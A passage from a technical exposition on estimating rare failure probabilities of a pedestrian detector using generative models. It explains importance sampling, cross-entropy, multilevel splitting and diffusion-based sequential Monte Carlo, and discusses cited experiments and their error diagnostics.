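The tester has to work in the space where the density is known. StyleGAN2's later latent spaces separate the digit classes better than the normal space does, but a neural network produces their vectors, and their density has no simple formula. A tester who finds a promising direction in one of those spaces still needs a proposal for z to compute the weights.

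### One proposal for several regions

Failures in region i contribute vᵢpᵢ to the overall failure probability. One set of draws can therefore give an estimate for every region:

p̂ᵢ = (1/(n vᵢ)) Σ F(zⱼ) w(zⱼ), summed over the draws in Rᵢ.

Here n counts all the draws, including those outside the region.

Suppose the proposal picks each of the four regions with probability 1/4 and then follows the latent density inside it. A draw from region i has weight 4vᵢ, which is 0.2 in night/rain. Of 10,000 draws, about 2,500 land in night/rain and 50 of those fail. The weights of the 50 failures add up to 10, and dividing by 10,000 × 0.05 gives the correct rate of 0.02. This is the equal allocation from direct counting, written with weights. Importance sampling saves tests only if the proposal also makes failures more likely to be drawn within each region.

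A mixture can do this for all the regions at once. The tester tunes a separate component to the failures in each region and picks a component at random for each draw. Owen shows that dividing by the density of the whole mixture gives a lower variance than dividing by the density of the component that produced the draw. A draw from the night/rain component that lands in night/clear then counts towards night/clear with the right weight.

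If the region depends on what the image shows, the tester has to estimate the latent share from a separate sample. With 10,000 images, a share of 0.05 has a relative error of 4.4%, which adds to the uncertainty in p̂ᵢ. Self-normalised importance sampling doesn't need the share, because it divides the total weight of the failures by the total weight of all the draws in the region. But a bound given by Owen implies that its relative variance for a rare failure is at least about 4/n for n draws in the region, so a 10% relative error takes at least 400 draws even with the best proposal.

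### Judging an estimate by its weights

The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the n values F(zⱼ)w(zⱼ), including the zeros, divided by √n. The exact binomial bound no longer applies because failures have different weights. An interval based on the standard error is reasonable if many failures contribute to the estimate, but poor if one or two dominate it.

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread:

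n_eff = (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ².

The effective sample size equals the number of draws, n, when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single draw has all the weight. Owen estimates the probability that a software project of ten tasks, each with a random duration, takes more than 70 days. A proposal that quadrupled the average length of every task gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 simulations, and one simulation had 43% of the weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks that directly determine the finishing date. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the estimated probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 1.1%.

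For a failure probability, the tester should compute the effective sample size, n_eff, from the failing draws only. The estimated relative error is then √(1/n_eff − 1/n), where n is the total number of draws. In the one-dimensional example, 450 draws give an effective sample size of about 82 and a relative error of 10%. If the tester includes the passing draws, the effective sample size is usually below ten, because a few draws with low z have very large weights even though they contribute nothing to the estimate.

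The standard error and the effective sample size both have weaknesses as diagnostics. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) found that the effective sample size formula rests on so many assumptions that it is hard to regard even as a reasonable approximation of the quantity it stands for. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that approximating the variance of an estimate is usually harder than computing the estimate itself. Neither diagnostic accounts for failures that the proposal never reached.

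A proposal that is too narrow can give the estimate infinite variance. In the one-dimensional example, the failures above 4 have a standard deviation of only 0.22. If the tester fits both the centre and the width of a normal proposal to them, the weights grow so fast at high z that the estimate's variance is infinite. This does little practical harm here because failures above 5 make up less than 1% of the total, but the usual justification for the standard error no longer holds.

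The common remedy is a defensive mixture, which draws a fraction α of the samples from the latent density itself, so no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1 and the original proposal centred at 4, the number of samples needed rises from 450 to at most about 510. With the same α, even a very poor proposal can't make the variance much more than ten times that of plain counting.

### Finding a proposal

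In the one-dimensional example, the tester knew where the failures were, but when their location is unknown, the cross-entropy method can search for them. It uses a family of proposals, such as normal distributions with different centres, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal q*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. For normal distributions with a fixed width, the best centre is the weighted average of the failing latent vectors.

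At the start there may be no failures to average. The method therefore uses a severity score, such as one minus the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present, and works towards the true failure threshold in stages:

1. Draw latent vectors from the current proposal, starting with the latent density, and compute their severity scores.
2. Set a temporary threshold that a fixed fraction of the draws exceeds, say the worst 20%, without going past the true threshold.
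3. Weight these draws by f(z)/q(z) and fit the next proposal to them.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the true one, and fit the proposal one last time.
5. Draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

In the one-dimensional example, with large samples and a fraction of 20%, the temporary thresholds are 0.84, 2.24, 3.43 and 4, and the centre of the proposal moves to 1.40, 2.59, 3.69 and 4.23. The last proposal needs about 450 samples for a 10% relative error, as does the proposal centred at 4. A single normal distribution can also concentrate on one group of failures and leave another unsampled.

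Sequential importance sampling also approaches the failures in stages, but it moves a population of samples instead of fitting a distribution at every stage. The tester starts with draws from the latent density and defines a slightly harder target distribution, which favours higher severity scores. The tester weights each sample by the new target density divided by the old one, then resamples, so that samples with high weights appear several times and those with low weights mostly disappear. A Markov chain then separates the copies by proposing random changes to each sample and accepting or rejecting them in a way that preserves the target distribution. After the last stage, the tester can fit a proposal to the population and use the weighted estimator. The changes have to be tested too, so the method often needs more tests overall than cross-entropy.

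Both methods depend on a severity score that shows progress before the first failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had only pass or fail results for a simulated humanoid that fell over about once in 110,000 episodes. They trained a model to predict failures from records of earlier, weaker versions of the same controller. Because the outcome from a given starting position was partly random, the best proposal was proportional to the original density times the square root of the failure probability. They needed about 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability, and 750 instead of 11,000 in a driving simulator. This works if the earlier versions fail in similar ways, and a tester could try it with early checkpoints of a pedestrian detector.

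### Why weights degenerate in many dimensions

Image generators often have hundreds of latent coordinates. When the coordinates are independent, the importance weight is a product of one factor per coordinate, so small errors in the proposal multiply.

Suppose z has 512 coordinates and the detector fails when the first exceeds 4, whatever the others are. A good proposal shifts the centre only along the first coordinate. But if the tester fits the centre to 100 failures, each of the other 511 coordinates will be off by about 0.1 by chance. Together these errors multiply the integral in the variance formula by about 166, and the number of samples needed for a 10% relative error rises from 450 to about 91,000. With only 25 failures, the errors are about 0.2 each and the number rises to about 400 billion, compared with 3 million for plain counting.

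The chi-squared and KL divergences between the ideal proposal and the actual one both describe this growth. The chi-squared divergence equals the relative variance per sample, and *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that it determines the sample size needed for accurate results across a broad class of problems. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the necessary sample size is approximately the exponential of the KL divergence. KL divergences add across independent coordinates, so the sample size can grow exponentially with dimension.

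In the 512-coordinate example with errors of 0.1, the exponential of the KL divergence is about 55, while the chi-squared divergence is about 910. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that rare, very large weights dominate the chi-squared divergence, while the logarithm in the KL divergence dampens them. It also gives a case where the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite. These results don't show that 55 tests are enough. Owen calculates that a 95% guarantee from Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem would require more than 6 trillion times the exponential of the KL divergence in tests. The theorem is useful for comparing proposals, but not for deciding how many tests to run.

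### A test on three simulators

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, compared sampling in a latent space with sampling outcomes directly. A normalizing flow is a generator made of invertible steps, so it can also turn an output back into its latent vector. They trained each flow on the results of simulated runs, such as the position and heading of a robot. The flow then replaces the simulator in producing outcomes, and the tester only has to decide whether each one is a failure.

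To decide this, they collected points representing each kind of failure, either corners of a box they specified or examples from the training data. They mapped each set of points into the latent space and computed the smallest ellipsoid containing it. A latent vector inside an ellipsoid counted as a failure, and the distance to the nearest ellipsoid was the severity score. For comparison, they also fitted ellipsoids and proposals directly in the space of outcomes.

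The simulators modelled a robot (three state variables), a racing car drifting around a corner (eight), and an F-16 jet whose automatic system has to pull it out of a dive (twelve). Kruse and colleagues trained the flows on 100,000 runs for the robot, 500,000 for the car and 1 million for the jet. They computed reference failure probabilities from separate sets of about 1 million runs for the robot and the car and 10 million for the jet. The table gives the mean deviation from the reference and its standard deviation, over 100 trials for the robot and the car and 20 for the jet. Coverage is the share of real failures with a generated sample nearby.

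| Simulator and reference | Method | Deviation | Coverage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 0.0072 | Latent, cross-entropy | +48% ± 7.5 | 0.79 | 4,560 |
| | Latent, sequential | +48% ± 11.8 | 0.71 | 9,330 |
| | Outcomes, cross-entropy | −54% ± 27.2 | 0.38 | 11,040 |
| | Outcomes, sequential | +6% ± 14.7 | 0.57 | 12,030 |
| Racing car, 0.0062 | Latent, cross-entropy | −4.0% ± 1.1 | 0.81 | 29,900 |
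| | Latent, sequential | −3.6% ± 3.2 | 0.79 | 61,200 |
| | Outcomes, cross-entropy | −1.0% ± 66.1 | 0.56 | 34,200 |
| | Outcomes, sequential | +6.0% ± 28.0 | 0.71 | 63,150 |
| F-16, 0.0043 | Latent, cross-entropy | −61.5% ± 0.1 | 0.59 | 300,000 |
| | Latent, sequential | −61.4% ± 0.3 | 0.58 | 622,500 |
| | Outcomes, cross-entropy | −100% ± 0.0 | 0.02 | 895,000 |
| | Outcomes, sequential | −99.9% ± 0.3 | 0.10 | 652,500 |

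Latent sampling had better coverage on all three simulators, and latent cross-entropy always needed the fewest samples. The method did best on the racing car. Cross-entropy on outcomes had a smaller average deviation there, but its spread of 66% makes a single run almost useless. On the robot, latent sampling overestimated the failure probability by nearly half. The ellipsoids may explain some of this, since an ellipsoid around a box also contains points outside the box. For safety, Kruse and colleagues prefer overestimating the failure probability to underestimating it.

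The F-16 result is the most troubling. Latent cross-entropy estimated a failure probability of about 0.0017, while the reference value was 0.0043. The relative deviation was −0.615, with a spread of only 0.001 across trials. A tester who judged the estimate by repeating it would be very confident in a number that is about 60% too low, and drawing more samples would reduce the spread without correcting the error.

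One possible cause is that the flow generates too few failures. Another is that the ellipsoids, which came from a small part of the training data, leave some failures out. The search may also have missed part of the failure set, but two different search methods gave nearly the same answer, which suggests that the flow or the ellipsoids are the cause. The paper has no experiment that separates flow error from ellipsoid error.

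A simple check could separate the errors from the flow, the ellipsoids and the search without new simulator runs. The tester would draw a million latent vectors from the standard normal distribution, pass them through the flow, and count the outcomes that break the actual limits on pitch and altitude. The difference between that fraction and the simulator's reference probability is the flow error. The difference between that fraction and the fraction of vectors inside the ellipsoids is the ellipsoid error. Any remaining difference between the fraction inside the ellipsoids and the weighted estimate comes from the search.

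The failures in this comparison are also common enough to estimate their probability without a flow. The million F-16 runs used for training should contain about 4,300 failures, and counting them would give the probability to within about 1.5%. Kruse and colleagues point out that a trained flow can be reused when the definition of failure changes. The method would save the most effort for much rarer failures, but the flow would then have few or no examples of failure to learn from.

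### Better proposals for many dimensions

Giving the proposal fewer parameters can reduce the error caused by high dimension. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses mixtures whose components can stretch in only eight directions and have the same width in all others. In 202 dimensions, a full covariance matrix has 20,503 separate entries, while the restricted version needs about 1,600 numbers. The restricted mixtures had the smallest error on two mathematical benchmarks, each tested in two sizes, and on an F-16 simulation with 202 random disturbances. The F-16 test evaluated the simulator directly, so no flow or ellipsoid could distort the result.

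A normalizing flow can also serve as the proposal. Its errors matter much less here than when it replaces the simulator, because its density can be computed and the weights correct for its shape. A badly trained flow increases the variance, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as the flow can generate every failure. *A Flow-Based Generative Model for Rare-Event Simulation* (2023) trained a flow to approximate the ideal proposal, and *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (2023) did so through a series of nested events, each rarer than the last.

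A single flow may still concentrate on one group of failures. In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) start with several normal distributions and pass them all through one shared flow. In each round, they draw a total of 100 samples from this mixture and a very broad distribution that covers other regions. They initially replace the pass or fail result with a smooth function of the severity score, then gradually sharpen that function. Training moves the mixture towards the failures, while a repulsion term pushes its components apart. After 700 rounds, they draw 2,000 fresh samples for the estimate, for a total of 72,000 evaluations.

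On a benchmark formula with 100 to 300 dimensions and failure probabilities near 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, the estimates varied by 6 to 13% between runs, and their averages were within about 3% of the reference. Plain counting would need nearly 300 million evaluations for a 10% relative error. In a two-dimensional test with four separate groups of failures and 100 samples per round, the error was 49% with two components and 2% with four. A tester usually doesn't know how many groups there are. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) offers a partial check, the effective number of proposals, which shows when several components duplicate one another.

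Helal and Elvira found another case of precise but wrong estimates. On a 51-dimensional problem with a strongly distorted input distribution, an earlier flow-based method called REIN gave an average estimate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, with a spread of only 3%. This was 78% below the true value of 1.37 × 10⁻⁵. The repulsive mixture gave 1.36 × 10⁻⁵ with a spread of 7%, but its final sample comes only from the learned mixture, without the broad distribution used in training. Drawing a small defensive share of that sample from the broad distribution would be a sensible precaution for a safety estimate.

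All of these benchmarks use formulas a computer can evaluate almost instantly. Generating 72,000 street images is feasible, but checking them by hand would be a lot of work. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) reduces the number of evaluations by fitting a fast statistical model of the severity score and using the same evaluations to build the proposal. The proposal uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each selected point. Owen warns that such approximations become harder as the dimension grows, so the approach is probably better suited to generators with a few meaningful inputs than to those with 512 latent coordinates.

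## Multilevel splitting for very small failure rates

Importance sampling depends on a good proposal distribution, which is hard to fit when the latent vector has hundreds of coordinates. Multilevel splitting doesn't need one. The tester draws samples from the latent density, keeps those on which the detector came closest to failing, and searches near them for samples that bring it closer still. The tester repeats this until enough samples fail. The product of the fractions kept in each round estimates the failure rate.

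Kahn and Harris introduced multilevel splitting in 1951 to study particle transmission, and engineers know an adaptive version of it as subset simulation. Corso and colleagues note that multilevel splitting works better in high dimensions than the cross-entropy method, and researchers have used it on driving policies with many parameters.

### A tiny probability as a product

Let S(z) be the severity score of the image G(z), and let the detector fail when S(z) reaches L*. The tester places rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = L* on the score. A latent vector that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so

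P(S ≥ L*) = P(S ≥ L₁) · P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) · … · P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_{K−1}).

Six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million. Suppose the latent vector is a single standard normal number and the detector fails above 4.75. The thresholds are then 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, and each factor is easy to estimate from a thousand samples.

With real images, nobody knows in advance which score thresholds give factors of 0.1. Adaptive multilevel splitting uses the samples to set each threshold as it runs. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) proves that, when the number of samples is large, this is as precise as using the best possible fixed thresholds.

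One run for a single region works as follows. The samples are usually called particles.

1. Draw N latent vectors from the latent density inside the region, generate the images, run the detector and compute the scores.
2. Rank the particles by score and set the next threshold so that the top tenth lies above it. If that threshold would reach L*, go to step 5.
3. Discard the other particles, then copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
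4. Move every particle by M steps of a Markov chain that never lets its score fall below the threshold, and return to step 2.
5. Count the fraction of particles that fail, and multiply it by 0.1 for every threshold set so far.

### Moves that stay inside the region

The moves have to preserve the latent density restricted to vectors that lie in the region and score above the current threshold. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a proposal that suits standard normal latent vectors:

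z′ = (z + sξ) / √(1 + s²),

where ξ is a fresh standard normal vector and s sets the step size. If z is standard normal, z′ is too, so the tester doesn't need to compare densities. The tester accepts z′ if it lies in the region and its score is high enough, and otherwise leaves the particle where it was.

An ordinary random walk, which adds noise to z without shrinking it, needs an extra check. If the ratio f(z′)/f(z) is below 1, the tester accepts the move with probability equal to that ratio. With 512 coordinates and steps of 0.1 in each, the tester rejects about three moves in four on this check alone.

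Since all particles start inside the region and never leave it, the product estimates the region failure rate pᵢ directly, without the latent share. If the region is a box, the tester can reject a move out of it by checking the coordinates, before generating an image. If the region depends on the content of the image, the tester has to generate the image first. Zhao and colleagues use splitting inside the small cells of their partition.

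### What 1,000 particles can achieve

Suppose an improved detector misses only one pedestrian in a million in day/clear. The tester uses 1,000 particles and keeps a tenth at each of six levels. If the particles at each level are independent, every level adds a relative variance of

(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009.

The squared relative errors of the six levels add up to 0.054, so the overall relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. Plain counting would need about 18.5 million images to match that. The adaptive version has the same precision, but it always keeps exactly a tenth of the samples, and the thresholds vary randomly instead.

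A fair comparison must also count the moves, because each one can require a new image. Under the table's assumption of 100 moves per particle after each threshold, estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes 501,000 tests.

| Failure rate | Levels | Idealised relative error | Tests by splitting | Tests by plain counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 19% | 301,000 | 278,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 23% | 501,000 | 18.5 million |
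| 10⁻⁸ | 8 | 27% | 701,000 | 1.4 billion |

Splitting saves nothing at the original day/clear rate of 0.0001. The savings start at lower rates and grow quickly, because each further tenfold drop in the rate adds only one level.

The 23% figure holds only if the particles are independent, and after copying they are not. The 1,000 particles at each new level start as copies of 100 survivors, about ten each. If the ten copies moved so little that they always passed or failed the next threshold together, each level after the first would be only as informative as 100 independent particles. The relative error would then be about 70%, even if the survivors were independent. More moves per level weaken the correlation, but each move requires a test.

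The theory also assumes that the score varies continuously. Many detectors report a confidence that rounds to exactly 0 or 1 in clear cases, so many images get the same score and the top tenth is undefined. Using the network's raw output, before its conversion to a probability, usually avoids these ties.

### The first use on neural networks

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied adaptive splitting to neural network verification. Their method estimates how much of a given set of inputs violates a property, whereas formal verifiers check whether any input in the set does. It needs a network, a score that reaches zero when the property fails, and a probability distribution over the inputs, called the input model. They used uniform distributions, either over a permitted range of inputs or over small changes to the pixels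 of one image. The latent density inside a region can also serve as the input model.

If a network never violates the property, the splitting thresholds keep rising forever. This problem doesn't arise when the event is known to be possible. Webb and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability, P_min. The running product of conditional probabilities can only shrink, so once it falls below P_min, they stop and report zero.

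Their main test used a small network that takes six numbers describing two cars' paths and predicts whether the cars collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network, finding violations of 172 and proving the other 328. With 10,000 particles, 1,000 moves per level and a tenth of the particles kept at each level, splitting gave the same result as formal verification on all 500. Plain counting with 10 billion samples missed the violations of eight properties and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

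The probabilities estimated by multilevel splitting closely matched those from plain counting where violations were common enough to count. Keeping a quarter or a half of the particles instead of a tenth biased the estimates for rarer violations, and longer chains reduced this bias. Changing the number of particles between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference.

Longer chains mattered more on images. For handwritten digits, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values, needed more moves. Webb and colleagues also tested a network with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, using only 300 particles, and their estimates again matched plain counting where plain counting was feasible.

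These settings are practical for small networks but slow for generated street scenes. Ten thousand particles with 1,000 moves each require 10 million tests per level. If generating and testing one image takes a tenth of a second, a single level takes about 12 days on one machine.

### What later work has changed

Tit, Furon and Rousset reduce computation by replacing only the lowest-scoring particle at each step with a copy of another, then moving only that copy. For perturbed ImageNet photographs, with two particles and a target probability of 10⁻¹⁵, their method averaged about 1,000 to 1,500 network evaluations per photograph. The steps must run one after another, so much of a graphics processor's capacity goes unused unless the tester handles several inputs at once.

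Using gradients to guide the moves can also help. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, used gradients that show how the network's output changes with its input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the internal activations of small language models and guided the moves with the gradient of the activations' probability density. In their tuning runs, the best random walk had about twice the error of the best gradient-guided moves, even though it took twice as many steps.

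Nobody knows the true density of those activations, so Parulekar and Liu had to fit an approximation, and they traced some severe underestimates to that approximation's poor fit in the tails. A latent space avoids this error because the tester knows the latent density exactly.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used that advantage in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They turned standard normal vectors into text prompts by a fixed rule and applied subset simulation to find how often language models give extremely long or repetitive answers. They describe the results as reference measures, not estimates of how often this happens in real use. Some estimates used only 200 evaluations, so they can't be very precise. If those evaluations were two levels of 100 particles, the relative error would be at least 42%. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related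 idea to partly written answers in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, giving more of the samples to answers that seem likely to end in failure.

The severity score has also changed, and *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns it from labelled examples by measuring how close an input lies to known failures in a network's internal representation. On 100 images of digits with random perturbations, plain counting gave an average failure rate of 0.00403. The learned scores gave between 0.00402 and 0.00403, while a traditional version of subset simulation gave 0.0096.

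Wang and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a badly set threshold that counted some non-failures as failures. More sampling can't correct this, so the last threshold has to coincide with actual failure. Their own method also needs examples of failure to learn from, and a tester may have none for a failure that occurs once in a million images.

Wrong labels do similar damage at such low rates. If one generated image in 100,000 contains no recognisable pedestrian, splitting towards low detector confidence will steer the samples towards those images. Each run ends with failures that people can inspect. If they judge 30% of them invalid, the tester can multiply the estimate by 0.7. The inspected images should come from several runs, because those from a single run may be near copies.

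### Confidence intervals

Cérou and Guyader's central limit theorem shows that, when N is large, the splitting estimate divided by the true rate is approximately normal with mean 1 and variance σ²/N. The smallest possible σ² is the independent-particle value used for the 23% above. Further terms measure how strongly a particle's position before a move still predicts whether its descendants will fail. These terms vanish if the moves make each particle's new position independent of where it started. The theorem covers adaptive thresholds and the usual Markov chain moves, under smoothness conditions on the score and the moves.

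For an estimate of 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 particles, the floor gives a 95% interval from about 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, calculated on a logarithmic scale. The real uncertainty is larger by an amount that can't be determined from a single run. A safer method is to repeat the whole run with fresh starting draws and use the spread of the results. If 20 runs have a relative standard deviation of 40%, their average has a standard error of about 9% and a 95% interval of roughly ±19%. This spread includes the effect of correlated chains within each run, but not any error that all the runs share. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, point out that chains can become trapped in one part of the space when failures lie in several.

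More is known about the idealised case, in which the score is continuous and the tester can draw independent samples above any threshold. In *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, Bréhier (2015) reports that the estimate is unbiased in this case, however many particles the tester replaces at each step. He also proves that, as the number of particles N grows, the probability of a large error falls at a faster exponential rate than in plain counting with N samples. But this comparison ignores the computation needed to move the particles. The analysis also doesn't cover moves made with a finite number of Markov chain steps, which are all that a tester can run.

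Replacing one particle at a time gives an especially simple interval in the idealised case. The number of replacements J before all the particles fail follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), where p is the failure rate. With 1,000 particles and p = 10⁻⁶, J is about 13,800, and the approximate 95% interval

ln(1/p) = (J ± 1.96√J) / N

runs from 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.26 × 10⁻⁶.

An unbiased estimate can be badly wrong in a typical run. With two particles, each replacement halves the estimate. If the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰, a typical run makes 46 replacements and gives an estimate of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, roughly 7,000 times too low. Occasional very high estimates bring the average back to 10⁻¹⁰. Two particles may be enough to test whether a rate is below some extremely small limit, but they are far too few to estimate the rate.

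Wang and colleagues prove a bound that holds at every level, even if the tester stops early. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true value. Although they call this an upper envelope, it limits only overestimation. At δ = 0.05, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ implies that the true rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸. A safety case needs an upper limit on the true rate, which this bound doesn't provide.

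### When a run stops without reaching a failure

When Webb and colleagues' method stops at P_min, the final estimate would certainly have been lower than P_min, but the true rate could still be higher because the estimate is random. Suppose P_min is 10⁻⁶ and the tester uses 1,000 independent particles. About half of all runs will stop and report zero if the true rate is exactly 10⁻⁶, and about 5% will if it is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Stopping therefore supports a 95% upper bound of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, but only if the particles really are independent.

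Tit, Furon and Rousset criticised the lack of an error guarantee and turned the stopping rule into a hypothesis test. The tester chooses a critical rate and an error probability α, then calculates how many replacements must pass without success before accepting that the rate is lower. For 1,000 particles, a critical rate of 10⁻⁶ and α = 0.05, the test requires about 14,010 replacements, slightly more than the 13,816 expected at the critical rate. The guarantee is exact for independent particles, but with Markov chains it holds only in the limit of many moves.

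Tit and colleagues compared this test with a formal verifier on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, using a critical rate of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test accepted all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, but also nine that the verifier had rejected. Tit and colleagues attribute these nine to a critical rate that was not low enough, and note that ten repeated runs gave identical decisions. The violations may be rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰, but the runs would also agree if the chains missed the same violations every time, and the verifier's results don't show how common the violations are.

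A tester who mainly needs an upper bound may do better with plain counting. Two million independent draws from the region without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. This takes about four times as many tests as the splitting run in the table, but the bound doesn't depend on the severity score or on how well the chains explore the region.

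## Rare-event sampling with diffusion models

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from pure noise and turn it into an image in many small steps. At each step, a neural network removes some of the noise, and the sampler usually adds a little fresh noise. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels generated in 200 such steps depends on about 39 million random numbers.

That whole chain of noise draws can serve as the latent vector. It has a standard normal density, so plain counting works as before. Importance sampling is harder, because a tester can't fit a proposal with 39 million coordinates to a few hundred failures. Computing the weights from the finished images is usually impossible, since an image's density is an integral over every chain that could have produced it. But the tester knows the density of each step and can compute the weights from those densities.

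### A weight for each step

An unguided step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network. Guidance shifts this mean in the direction that increases a reward, a function with high values for images near the event of interest. For the pedestrian detector, the tester could base the reward on the severity score.

The guided and unguided steps have the same spread and differ only in their means. Let θ be the shift divided by the standard deviation of the step's noise, and let ε be the fresh noise. At the image that the guided step produces, the unguided density divided by the guided density is

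exp(−θ·ε − ‖θ‖²/2).

This is the importance weight for one step with a shifted normal proposal. The weight of the whole chain is the product of the weights over all steps. The sampler already has θ and ε, so computing the weight requires no extra run of the network.

However, the product can vary so much between chains that a few of them dominate the estimate. If the shift has length 0.3 at each of 200 steps, a typical chain has a weight of e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001, and a change of one standard deviation in the log weight changes the weight by a factor of about 70.

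### Resampling during generation

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, reduce this problem by removing unpromising chains before they finish. Their method, DireSMC, guides a population of particles through a sequence of tilted distributions. Let pₖ be the distribution of unguided images with k steps left, and let rₖ be the reward at that point. The tilted distribution is proportional to

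pₖ(x) · exp(rₖ(x)).

The reward is zero at the start, when the images are pure noise, and by the end it concentrates the distribution on the event.

1. Draw N noise images and give each a weight of 1.
2. Take one guided step with every particle. Multiply its weight by the density ratio above and by exp(new reward − old reward).
3. If the effective sample size falls below half of N, resample the particles in proportion to their weights and give every copy the average weight.
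4. If desired, separate the copies with Markov chain moves that preserve the tilted distribution.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the images are finished. Divide each weight by the exponential of the final reward, add up the results for the images in the event, and divide by N.

Without resampling, the rewards cancel and only the density ratios remain. With resampling, the rewards determine which particles the method copies along the way.

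A half-finished image is too noisy to judge, so a good reward has to depend on the likely final image. Subedi and colleagues use the network's prediction of the finished image to estimate how likely the final result is to cross the threshold. They introduce the guidance gradually because these predictions are poor in the early steps.

The paper's main theorem states that the expected estimate equals the event's probability under the sampler's own distribution, regardless of the number of particles, the number of steps or the quality of the guidance. The theorem requires the Markov chain moves to preserve the tilted distributions exactly, but the moves in the paper's experiments do so only approximately. The main climate tests don't use these moves.

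Without guidance or resampling, the relative variance is the same as for plain counting. Ideal guidance throughout sampling almost eliminates the variance if the starting noise has little influence on the finished image, but poor guidance can increase it.

As with splitting, an unbiased estimate can be far off in practice. When Subedi and colleagues halved one smoothing setting in a climate test, the average of 16 runs was 22% below the reference, with a standard error of about 8%. Two of the runs had collapsed. In one run of another test, the descendants of a few particles came to dominate, and the estimate was 72% too high. Besides repeating the whole run, a tester should therefore check how many of the original particles still have descendants among the failures.

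### Tests on a mixture and a climate emulator

The first test used a two-dimensional mixture of seven normal distributions, for which Subedi and colleagues could calculate the correct probabilities. They estimated how often the first coordinate exceeds thresholds from 7 to 10. They also trained a small diffusion model on the mixture. At the highest threshold, where the probability is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, the relative error with 1,000 particles was 21% without resampling, 17% with resampling, and 8% with both resampling and Markov chain moves. Plain counting with 1,000 samples would have a relative error of about 760%.

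The second test used a climate emulator, a diffusion model trained on the output of a physics-based climate model to generate monthly weather maps. The events were extremely hot and extremely dry Julys in the Pacific Northwest, with 1.5 °C of global warming. Each run used 1,024 particles and 200 steps. The table gives results from 16 runs per event.

| Reference probability | Estimate divided by reference | Relative error of one run | Speed-up over plain counting |
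|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 7% | 9 times |
| 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 11% | 47 times |
| 1.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 8% | 1,413 times |

The speed-ups account for the extra computation guidance requires, since each guided sample took 7.7 times as much computation as an unguided one. The largest speed-up is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 854 to 2,551. For events with a probability of about one in ten, guidance saved almost no computation and sometimes increased the total.

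The reference probabilities came from about nine million unguided draws from the same emulator. They show that DireSMC samples the emulator correctly, but not how often such Julys really occur, because the emulator may misrepresent the climate model, and the climate model may misrepresent the climate. For the pedestrian detector, the equivalent test would compare a guided estimate with the failure rate in a very large unguided sample of images from the same generator.

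Subedi and colleagues also estimated how the probability of exceeding a fixed heat threshold changes with warming. Their estimates rose from about one in a million with no warming to 95% at 4 °C. Checking the lowest estimate by plain counting would take on the order of 100 million draws, so they had no reference for an event this rare.

### Why the number of steps matters more for rarer events

The theorem applies to the images that the sampler produces with its chosen number of steps. Because that number is finite, the distribution of these images differs slightly from that of an ideal, continuous diffusion process. The resulting error in a probability is called the discretisation bias.

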